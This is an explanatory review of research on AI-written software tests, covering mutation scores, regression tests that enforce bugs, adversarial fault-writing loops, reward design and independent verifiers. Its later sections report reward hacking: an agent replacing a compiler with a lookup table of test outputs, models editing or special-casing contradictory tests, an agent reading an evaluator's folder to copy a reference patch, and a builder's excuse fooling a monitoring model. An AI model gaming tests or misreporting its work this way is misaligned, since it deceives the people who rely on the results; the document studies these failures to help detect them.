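The score of 0.100 for catch blocks means emptying an error handler made a check fail about one time in ten. A test often has to make something else fail, such as a dependency, before it can reach a handler. Explicit throw statements scored 0.475, perhaps because a bad argument is often enough to trigger them. Some of the misses may not be flaws in the tests, though, because emptying a catch block that only writes to a log may change nothing that a test could reasonably check.

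PIT, a standard mutation tool for Java, gave the same tests much higher scores, including 0.445 for catch blocks and 0.927 for `if` conditions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that PIT's scores are too high. However, those scores almost equal the shares of catch blocks and `if` conditions that PIT could mutate (0.453 and 0.930), so it's hard to tell how much the scores reflect the tests.

The assertions were fairly strong when the result was a single value but weaker when it was an object with several parts. When BlindSpotEval replaced the details of a returned object with default values, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases. The tests also scored lower on exceptions, and one likely cause is assertions that accept any error, which can't distinguish a rejected password from a lost connection.

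For the 700 simple functions, Shi and colleagues used only GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B. Negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered, so complicated code can't be the only reason tests neglect them. Coverage of null inputs was higher, but the set had only 74 parameters that could be null. Assertions on returned values stayed strong where there were enough cases to judge. Catch blocks can't be compared, because the simple functions had none that the study could score.

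### Tests that lock in a mistake

Regression tests also treat the existing code as correct, which is a problem when it is already wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to base expected values on what a program does rather than on what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens to the resulting tests as a project develops.

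They used 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose and then merge into a project. The requests came from three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had four steps:

1. Plant faults in and around the functions that each pull request changed, 60,780 in all.
2. Discard any fault that the project's own tests catch, on the assumption that the developers would have noticed it before merging.
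3. Keep a fault only if a model, in up to eight attempts, can write a test that passes on the correct code and fails on the faulty code. This removes equivalent mutants.
4. Give Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and have it write a test for the changed lines. It gets up to six turns to make the test pass, and never sees the correct version.

Charoosaei and colleagues then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible outcomes. The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals.

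| Outcome | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% (8.4–26.2) | 8.4% (5.6–11.6) | 16.9% (12.8–20.1) |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% (1.3–4.7) | 2.4% (1.7–3.3) | 4.8% (3.4–5.9) |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% (50.8–77.9) | 69.5% (60.3–77.0) | 41.4% (34.6–46.4) |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% (9.3–24.8) | 19.7% (12.6–28.5) | 37.0% (30.6–46.3) |

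The intervals are wide because results varied a lot between pull requests. Even so, in every project the interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the interval for fault-revealing tests.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reverses a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call that doesn't specify one raises an error. The generated test asserts that this call should raise an error, so it passes on the faulty code and would fail once the fault was fixed. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, like this one, expected an exception.

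AI-written tests can enforce faults in the code they are meant to check, for two reasons. First, the model has little information besides the faulty code, so it tends to take its expected values from that code. Second, the usual workflow accepts a test only if it passes on the same code, so the tool rewrites or discards any test that fails because it detects the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them, but a developer using such a tool would normally be left with only the weak and fault-enforcing tests. Fault-enforcing tests make up 21% of that remaining group in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

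A test that expects buggy behavior will fail once someone fixes the bug. The failure looks as if the fix broke something, so the developer has to work out whether to trust the code or the test. To see whether such tests disappear on their own, Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests. At the end of the period, 83–91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten that code. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

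These percentages apply only to code that already contains a mistake the project's tests have missed. The share of all generated regression tests that protect a bug would also depend on how often developers merge such mistakes. The faults were artificial, and a single small model wrote the tests. A more capable model might well recognise more faults, but that would help only if the workflow reported a failing test as a possible bug instead of discarding it.

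Charoosaei and colleagues advise developers to check a test's expected values against the specification or the pull request description before merging the test. This is sensible, but *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Having a separate verifier write the tests from the specification avoids copying from the code.

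### Whether people test any better

The happy path is programmers' term for the route through a program when nothing goes wrong. Shi and colleagues describe the models' preference for testing it as a bias long seen in human-written tests, although their study includes no such tests.

Other studies do support the claim about people. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception that occurred. Among methods that raised at least one exception, the median method raised one in 10% of its calls. Python's calendar library, for example, has a function that returns the number of days in a month. The library's test suite calls it 221 times, and only three of those calls supply an invalid month. Three may be enough, since an error path doesn't need hundreds of tests. But the 10% figure leaves out every method whose error handling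 the tests never triggered.

*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) found that even Java test suites with high coverage mostly exercised ordinary behaviour. It also describes a study by Dalton and colleagues in which about 39% of 417 Java projects had no test dedicated to an expected exception.

Some evidence even suggests that agents try more unusual inputs than people do. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared Python test files from agents' and people's pull requests:

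| Input | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Zero | 27.7% | 11.2% |
| Empty collection | 15.0% | 8.1% |

This doesn't contradict BlindSpotEval, because agents could miss most of their obligations and still miss fewer than people. But it is weak evidence. The analysis recognised only values written directly into a call, so a tester who first stored an empty list in a variable got no credit. It also found no negative numbers in either group, probably because Python parses −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, while the analysis searched for a single constant.

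The number of assertions in a test doesn't show how much the test checks. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) reports that AI-written test methods in real projects tend to contain more assertions than human-written ones. But a test could have ten assertions that a result exists and still not check its value.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI-written and human-written tests directly. The AI-written tests belong to a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks, usually deciding for itself when to write a test. The human-written tests come from pandas and from Django, a web framework. For each test, Leith undid the code change that had arrived with it and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. Of Claude's tests, 96.6% failed, compared with 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of those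 in pandas. The gap between Claude and Django could be chance, and the data rule out, at 95% confidence, that Claude's tests were worse by more than 3.3 percentage points. In all three projects, most of the tests that still passed did so because their assertions held under both the old behaviour and the new.

Leith's result is a good reason to doubt that current models write obviously worse tests than people, but it isn't conclusive. The three projects contain different code, so one project's tests could score better because its program is easier to test. Most of the analysis scores tests individually, so it can't reveal missing tests. When whole suites were scored, Claude's killed 58.8% of mutants, and Django's killed 58.3% in a similarly sized part of its code. Because the method assumes the finished code is correct, it can't detect expected values copied from the code's incorrect output.

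The regression-test study also can't show whether people or models write better tests. It excluded every fault that the developers' tests had caught, leaving only faults that people had missed. A fair comparison would have people and models write tests for the same functions and score both against the same list of obligations. ObligBench has the functions and the list, but no human tests. Shi and colleagues searched for existing tests that the models might have memorised and found no likely match for any of the 895 complex functions, so someone would first have to write the human tests.

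## Setting a fault-writing model against a test-writing model

In an adversarial loop, one model writes tests and another writes faults that the tests miss. The test writer gets the surviving faults as feedback, as GPT-5.4 did with surviving mutants when that feedback helped it, and writes new tests for them. The fault writer then tries again, and the loop continues up to a set number of turns. Some systems use the loop only to produce a better test suite, while others also train the models on the results.

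### One round of the loop

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loop called AdverTest and illustrates it with a real bug in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. One method places blocks side by side in a container and calculates the width left for the right-hand block. If the left-hand block was wider than the container, the result was negative and caused an error. The developers fixed this by replacing a negative result with zero.

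The table shows a simplified version with made-up numbers.

| Version of the calculation | Container 100, left block 30 | Container 100, left block 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: max(container − left, 0) | 70 | 0 |
| Mutant A: container − left | 70 | −20, which causes an error |
| Mutant B: max(container − left, 10) | 70 | 10 |

1. The test writer starts with an ordinary layout, a left block of 30, and expects 70. The fault writer produces mutant A.
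2. The system runs the test on mutant A, which also gives 70 and survives.
3. The test writer sees the original line and the changed one. It adds a test with a left block of 120, which checks only that the method finishes without an error. This test passes on the correct version and fails on mutant A.
4. The fault writer tries the same line again and produces mutant B.
5. The system runs both tests on mutant B. It gives 70 in the first and finishes without an error in the second, so it survives. The test writer adds an assertion that the remaining width is 0, which kills it.

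Mutant A exposed a missing input, and mutant B exposed a weak assertion on that input. In the real run, the fault writer made 70 mutants. Two of them resembled the old bug and survived the first tests, which led the test writer to try a left block that was too wide. The four other tools in the comparison missed the bug.

AdverTest's fault writer also puts mutants on lines that no test runs. After the initial tests and mutants, the two models take five turns in total, and the test writer goes last so that it can respond to the final batch of mutants.

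### What the loop adds

Chang and colleagues ran AdverTest on 200 bugs from Defects4J and 47 from GrowingBugs, a newer collection of real Java bugs. Every tool wrote its tests from the fixed code, and a bug counted as caught if a test failed only on the buggy version. The strongest competing tool was HITS, which has a language model split a complex method into slices and write tests for each slice.

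| Tool | Defects4J bugs caught | GrowingBugs bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| AdverTest with DeepSeek | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| HITS with DeepSeek | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| AdverTest with GPT-OSS-120B | 57.1% | Not run |
| HITS with GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9% | Not run |
| EvoSuite | 44.4% | 40.4% |

The paper's reported gains of 8.56% over HITS and 50.20% over EvoSuite are relative, equal to about 5 and 22 percentage points. On GrowingBugs, the lead over HITS is only two bugs, 31 to 29. A significance test on Defects4J favours AdverTest, but it pools the results from both language models. Since the gap was much wider with GPT-OSS-120B, the test doesn't rule out chance as the explanation for the smaller gap with DeepSeek.

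The researchers tested which parts of the system matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, using GPT-OSS-120B on 50 of the Defects4J bugs.

| Version | Bugs caught out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full AdverTest | 27 |
| A rule-based tool writes the mutants | 23 |
| The test writer knows that mutants survived, but not which ones | 20 |
| The test writer sees only which lines its tests missed | 17 |
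| No loop, only the first set of tests | 13 |

The loop roughly doubled the number of bugs caught, and details of surviving mutants helped more than coverage did. It is less certain that model-written faults work better than rule-based ones, because the difference was four bugs. How much the loop itself contributed is also a bit uncertain, because in a separate nine-turn experiment, on what should be the same 50 bugs, the first tests caught 35.3%, compared with 26% in the table. The rate then rose to 67.6%, while line coverage rose only from 88.0% to 94.8%.

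These results are about regression testing, and the set-up helps AdverTest somewhat. The fault writer sees the fixed code, so it can recreate the old bug by undoing the fix, as mutant A does. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that for most bugs, no mutant changes code that the fix introduced. Someone looking for an unknown bug would have only the buggy version.

### Rewards for a test writer

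In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each one a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward for writing a test depends only on how many faults it catches, a test that always fails, even on correct programs, scores highest. Rewarding only validity, though, lets a trivial test score as well as a thorough one.

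Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train a code writer and a test writer with opposed rewards. The test writer reads the code before attacking it:

Code reward = ½ × (share of old tests passed + share of new tests passed)

Test reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Difficulty = ½ × (share of old tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1)

The old tests come from a "Mistake Book", a list of tests that earlier code failed and that the code writer has not yet mastered. If a problem has no old tests, the code reward is the share of new tests passed, and difficulty is 1 minus that share. Validity is the share of tests that run, don't repeat another test and have the right expected value. The weight α is normally 0.5.

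Suppose there are no old tests and the test writer produces five new ones. If all five are valid but trivial, the code passes them and the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If four have the right expected value and two of the five expose a bug, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Nonsense expected values don't raise the reward by themselves, because the system replaces them with a reference solution's answers before running the code.

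Wang and colleagues tried other weights on their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They scored it by multiplying the percentage of valid tests by the mutation score. With α at 0.5, it scored 7.14. With α at 0, so that only difficulty counted, it scored 3.94, below the 4.35 of a model that had only imitated existing tests. With α at 1, the test writer ended up producing trivial tests from which the code writer learned little.

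Averaged over three benchmarks, models trained this way scored only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points higher at coding than models trained on human-written tests, depending on their size. In self-play, another baseline, one model writes both the code and the tests. Showing that model its own code is unsafe, because it could write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them. Code-A1 beat self-play on the combined test score at all three sizes, but only because more of its tests were valid. When each model had five attempts, self-play had the higher mutation score at every size.

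One example suggests that the test writer learned to choose inputs likely to reveal bugs. The task was to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code writer's solution passed the human-written tests but could return the same set twice. The test writer also missed this bug before training, but afterwards it tried lists that expose it, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

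*MIST-RL* discourages repetition more directly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, have a model write tests one after another and reward each according to what it adds:

| Result of the new test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails on the original program | A large penalty, and the suite ends |
| Passes but kills no new mutant | A penalty that grows exponentially with the number of tests so far |
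| Passes and kills new mutants | A weighted sum of assertion quality and the difficulty of the newly killed mutants |

If the first test kills mutants 1, 2 and 3, a second test that kills only 2 and 3 gets a penalty. A third test that kills 3 and 4 gets credit only for 4. The mutants come from fixed rules, so they don't adapt to the test writer.

Training raised CodeRM-8B's mutation score on HumanEval+ from 45.5% to 74.0% and reduced its average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1. When Zhu and colleagues stopped taking earlier kills into account, the score fell to 65.1%, and when they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

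The improvement was much smaller when the tests had to catch a model's own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used each suite to choose the best of ten candidate programs for every problem. The new tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of the 164 problems and CodeRM-8B's tests on 45.7%, a difference of five problems.

### Wrong variants of a patch

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train a single model to fix reported problems in real software projects and to write a test for each fix. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrites the patch into plausible but wrong variants, which the paper calls semantic mutants, and fixed rules supply more variants. The test must catch all of these, as well as wrong patches from the trained model's other attempts. The project's reference tests, which the trained model never sees, confirm that each of these is wrong.

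For one patch to matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the adversary wrote eight variants covering five types of fault, including wrong boundaries and wrong values. The model's test caught all eight, while a test that only checked whether the reported error had gone away would catch at most one.

The reward has four parts:

Reward = 3 × (patch is correct) + 1 × test score + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × process

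Test score = share of variants caught + 0.5 if the test catches them all − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 for a test that passes a wrong patch and 0.25 for one that rejects a correct patch. A variant counts as caught only if an assertion fails, so a crash does not count. The model gets extra credit for individual assertions that catch variants, and assertions that catch the same variant share the credit. The weights ensure that every correct patch scores higher than every wrong one.

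Mohsin and colleagues intend the penalty to prevent a test that always fails from scoring well, but it seems too small to do so alone. Under the formula, such a test alongside a correct patch would score 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, while a sound test that caught 80% of the variants would score 0.8.

But in practice, the tests accepted more correct patches and rejected more wrong ones as training progressed. The researchers measured this on a fixed set of patches. The final column of the table covers 270 problems that they excluded from training but had used while developing the method.

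| Training | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Discrimination | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0.45 | 35.2% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 0.52 | 39.6% |
| Full reward | 87.4% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 43.0% |

Rewarding correct patches alone accounts for 4.4 of the 7.8 points gained in the last column. The rest of the reward added 3.4, or about nine problems. In another experiment, the researchers also penalized individual assertions for rejecting correct patches. The tests then accepted 84% of alternative correct patches, up from 78%, and rejected no fewer wrong ones. This suggests the original reward probably left the tests somewhat too strict.

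### How the loop breaks

The loop can mistake an equivalent mutant for a gap in the tests. Chang and colleagues report that 3.45% of AdverTest's mutants were equivalent, while 36.2% of the mutants that compiled survived. If the two percentages refer to roughly the same set, about one survivor in ten is equivalent. That share should grow as the test writer kills the others. Equivalent mutants mainly waste effort, because AdverTest gives no credit for a failure that also occurs on the original program.

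Unrealistic faults could do more harm, since a model might learn to catch only bugs that nobody would write. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) need programs that pass the test writer's latest test but fail a set of reference tests. Asking a model for such a program would take little compute, but the bugs would be contrived. Instead, they have the model make many ordinary attempts at the problem, and they keep one that meets both conditions.

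With this training, 37.0% of a 7-billion-parameter model's tests had the right expected value and exposed a bug, compared with 16.2% for an earlier model trained on fixed examples. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the buggy programs for both training and evaluation, so the result may not carry over to bugs from other sources.

Mohsin and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by changing the adversary:

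| Source of variants in training | Training problems where the test caught every variant | Fresh variants caught later | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 100% | 66% | 40.4% |
| Rules and a weak model | 99% | 71% | 41.1% |
| Rules and a model from the same family | 95% | 78% | 41.9% |
| Rules and Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% | 43.0% |

Tests that did better in training did worse on fresh variants, so a developer who looked only at the training figures would have picked the weakest adversary.

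The researchers also tried tests from the model trained against Claude Opus 4.8 on other sources of faults. The tests rejected 91% of variants made with familiar rules, 84% of those made with new rules, 79% of those from a model that had played no part in training, and 74% of real wrong patches from other systems. The real patches were probably harder to reject, rather than the model being over-tuned, because its tests had shown almost the same decline before reinforcement learning, from 80% to 62%. Most of the benefit of training carried over to the real patches.

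Catching every variant in a small sample is weak evidence that a test is reliable, even against a single adversary. If a test catches all of *M* randomly chosen variants, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*). This limit is 8.9% for 32 variants and 31% for eight, the number the system draws for each patch in training.

The fault writer and the test writer may also overlook the same fault, and then nothing in the loop reveals it. The evidence on this is indirect. When Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, the fault writer left many tested lines without a mutant, so the test writer got no feedback about them. Forcing the fault writer to mutate those lines raised the number of bugs caught from 7 to 11 out of 12. In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, the adversary from the test writer's own model family was less useful than Claude Opus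 4.8, which is consistent with shared blind spots. But Claude was also the stronger model, which could also explain the result.

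## Separating the model that checks from the model that builds

Tests are weak evidence when the builder wrote them or could see them. The builder may have worked to pass the tests rather than meet the specification, or the tests may share its misreading of the specification or leave out cases the builder missed. Using a separate model to check the work can help, but how much depends on which of these problems occurred.

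### Visible and held-out tests

Tests that the builder never sees can reveal whether it worked towards the ones it did see. Sion and April call the difference the evaluation gap:

Evaluation gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The visible and held-out tests come from the same specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. In their version, a program passes a set only if it passes every test in it. If an agent builds 20 programs, and all 20 pass the visible tests but 13 pass the held-out tests, the gap between the two pass rates is 100% − 65% = 35 percentage points.

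In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) calculate the gap for each program from the shares of visible and held-out tests it passes. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and the visible tests, and revises its program over many rounds. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query.

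Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did 43 to 48 points worse on the held-out tests, depending on the procedure for choosing which draft to develop further. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. It handled each feature in separate code, so the part that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a join.

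The most blatant case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier draft in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

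*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. That seems too broad. The held-out tests are harder, so an honest agent that can handle simple queries but not complicated ones would also show a gap. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits and many more cases like the database. They also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. (The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.) Whether the gap comes from reward hacking or lack of ability, it misleads someone deciding whether to release the program. But hiding tests only stops an agent from memorising them, and doesn't help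 if the agent can't do the harder task.

Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Human supervision doesn't necessarily close the gap. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, aiming to pass a standard suite of over 900 C programs. The compiler passed the whole suite and 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors saw a test fail because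 of the omission.

Having an agent review its own work doesn't look like a dependable substitute for a separate check. In earlier experiments, described in an appendix to the paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, agents improved code against a public score while the researchers tracked a private score closer to real use. On 43 tasks about speeding up code for graphics processors, 78.5% of attempts improved the public score but not the private one. That share fell to 59.1% when the agent had to review its work for shortcuts after each improvement. On ten other optimisation problems, the same instruction raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

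### Tests that contradict the specification

A gap can come from weakness as well as shortcuts, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the specification. In one task, a function that counts certain integers between 10 and 20 should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. Other altered tests keep the correct assertion and add one that conflicts with it, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. The model's instructions were to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests.

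On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with conflicting assertions. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, or counted calls and gave a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory assertions both passed.

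The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. On short problems with conflicting assertions, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest, so part of the behaviour may be confusion about whether to follow the tests or the specification. Letting models hand the task back to a person also helped. On the software tasks with conflicting assertions, this lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These models are from 2025, but the developers' reports on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 suggest that the problem persisted in 2026.

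Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them. The builder apparently needs some feedback from the tests, but it is difficult to provide that without revealing enough for the builder to write code that only satisfies the tests.

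Zhong and colleagues also had a second model read the records of successful attempts and look for cheating. It caught 86–89% of the cases on short problems but only 42–65% on the software tasks. One builder was asked to replace an outdated setting but wrote code that still preferred the old one, and explained this as backward compatibility. The second model accepted the explanation, which shows how a checker that reads the builder's reasons can adopt the builder's mistakes.

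Security patches can also pass a narrow test without fixing the problem. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 real bugs and the tests maintainers had added with their own fixes. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only 60.7%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

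In one bug, PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was an empty array. A defensive patch can stop the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints are text. That patch passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Some other failures may reflect design choices that the bug report didn't mention, so a third is probably a slightly high estimate of the share of bad patches. Still, *PatchBench* (2026) describes the same pattern. Of 81 GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped the original crash but failed further checks, 41 only guarded against the symptom with an incomplete local check.

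### A verifier that sees the specification first

Sion and April propose dividing the work among a builder, a verifier and a person who decides on release:

1. Before any code exists, the person approves a list of what the verifier must demonstrate for each requirement. One example is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.
2. In Phase A, the verifier receives the specification, this list and the names of the functions it can call. It writes tests without seeing the code, and then freezes them.
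3. In Phase B, the verifier reads the code but can't change it. It adds tests aimed at weak points, such as mutants that survived, and leaves the Phase A tests alone.
4. If the program fails a test, the builder gets a counterexample containing the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violates. For the payment rule, this could be a request that times out, a retry and two recorded transactions. The builder doesn't get the test's code or a suggested fix.
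5. The builder repairs the program or rejects the counterexample as contrary to the specification. The verifier runs the frozen tests again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. A report lists what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what nobody checked, and the person decides.

The restrictions on Phase A keep its tests from taking their expected values from faulty code, as the regression tests in the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas experiment often did. Phase B looks for changes to the code that the existing tests would miss. The verifier doesn't repair anything because it could then be biased toward its own code.

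Sending only counterexamples is a compromise between showing the builder the tests and hiding them. The builder could still write a special case for the one input it was given. The frozen suite can catch this only if it tests the same requirement with other inputs.

The separation also has to work in practice. In an early version of Le and colleagues' set-up, the agent could read a folder meant for the evaluator. It opened a configuration file, found the location of the maintainers' patch and made identical edits. Other agents found fixes through a web search or in the project's history, as a human developer might.

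### What the study found

Sion and April tested the two phases and the counterexample loop on three small Python services. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote one for room booking, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote one for equipment loans. The services contain a total of 46 seeded faults. Each fault is a small edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses and how they would test them.

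Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program and tests for it in each of five runs per service. Verifiers then wrote more tests directly from the specification, without the approved list or the final report. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on it and passed on the reference program.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
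| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Sion and April compared the builder with the two-phase verifier by checking, for each fault, whose tests caught it in more of the five runs. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would be 26 in 4,096, or about 0.6%. In the same test between GPT-5.5 and the same-model verifier, the same-model verifier did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33,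 giving a corrected *p*-value of 0.0005.

Typically, the builder had implemented a subtle rule correctly but not tested it. For example, a client attaches a key to a payment so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties that key to the user, but one seeded fault ties it to the login session instead. A similar fault affects the marker that keeps a user's place in a long list. Five runs gave ten chances to catch these two faults. The builder's tests caught none, and the two-phase verifier caught six.

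The result is good evidence that another pass by the same model in a fresh context finds gaps in the builder's tests, but weaker evidence that separation is the reason. Unlike the builder, the two-phase verifier used a median of about 126,000 additional tokens and was shown up to six surviving mutants, which it could write tests for. A useful control would be to give the builder the same budget and mutants and measure how much of the difference remained.

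The data also don't clearly favour hiding the code. Within the two-phase condition, Phase A caught 27 fault-and-run combinations that Phase B missed, Phase B caught 7 that Phase A missed, and both caught 186. Sion and April take this to mean that Phase A does most of the detecting, but Phase B came second and only had to add to existing tests. A verifier that worked from both the specification and the code from the start detected slightly more than one that saw only the specification, 93.7% against 90.6%. This isn't too surprising, because the builder's code was correct, so the verifier couldn't pick up a mistake from reading it. The study therefore didn't test the main argument for Phase A, which concerns cases where the builder's code is faulty.

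### Correct programs that failed the check

A separate verifier can also be wrong about the specification. Sion and April call a test a false oracle if it fails on the reference program because it checks for the wrong behaviour. They initially counted 7–11% of the verifiers' tests as invalid, but 282 of these 323 tests failed because of a defect in the software that ran them. Python testers often write one test function and supply a list of inputs to run it on. The study's software called every function without inputs, so these tests crashed on every program.

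Sion and April kept the registered results and then rescored the same tests with the defect repaired. The next table shows how often a rule that blocks release after any failed test would have stopped a correct program.

| Verifier | Genuine false oracles | Correct programs blocked, as first run | Correct programs blocked, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, specification only | 1.9% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
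| Same model, specification and code | 1.0% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 0.7% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 2.3% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The builder's own tests blocked none, as expected, because the builder had kept working until they passed. The rescoring hardly changed the detection results. After it, the two-phase verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none, and better than GPT-5.5 on 10 and worse on none.

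Even a false-oracle rate below 1% can block a release, because one failed test is enough. If each of a suite's 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. A wrong test won't always block the program, because the builder can sometimes pass it by changing a behaviour that the specification leaves open. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5's tests blocked nothing after the rescoring, despite having the highest share of false oracles.

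Excluding tests that fail on the reference program doesn't remove every unfair test. Two correct programs still failed because a test required the service to accept passwords containing characters that it couldn't encode. The specification leaves open whether the service must accept such passwords, but the reference program happened to accept them, so the test counted as valid.

The counterexample loop gave some protection because the builder could dispute the counterexamples it received. In one booking run, it reported that the verifier's functions were missing their arguments and left its code unchanged. None of the bad counterexamples made a final program incorrect. A person who saw only the verdict "blocked" would have missed that exchange, which is a good reason to show the disputed tests too.

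### How far the result goes

All 15 of the builder's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so the evaluation gap was zero. In an earlier pilot on 20 short problems, the only failure came from a hidden test that required something the specification didn't. Because there was no bad program to stop, the study can't show how often the verifier would catch one. Detection rates on seeded faults are a substitute, but those faults may not resemble the mistakes agents make.

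The builder and the two-phase verifier differed on only 12 of the 46 faults, and the verifier did better on 11 of those. Seven of the 11 were in room booking. The other four were in the service that Sion and April wrote, whose specification they had revised after a pilot to state several subtle interactions precisely. On equipment loans, the builder and all three same-model verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, which left the verifiers no room to improve on the builder.

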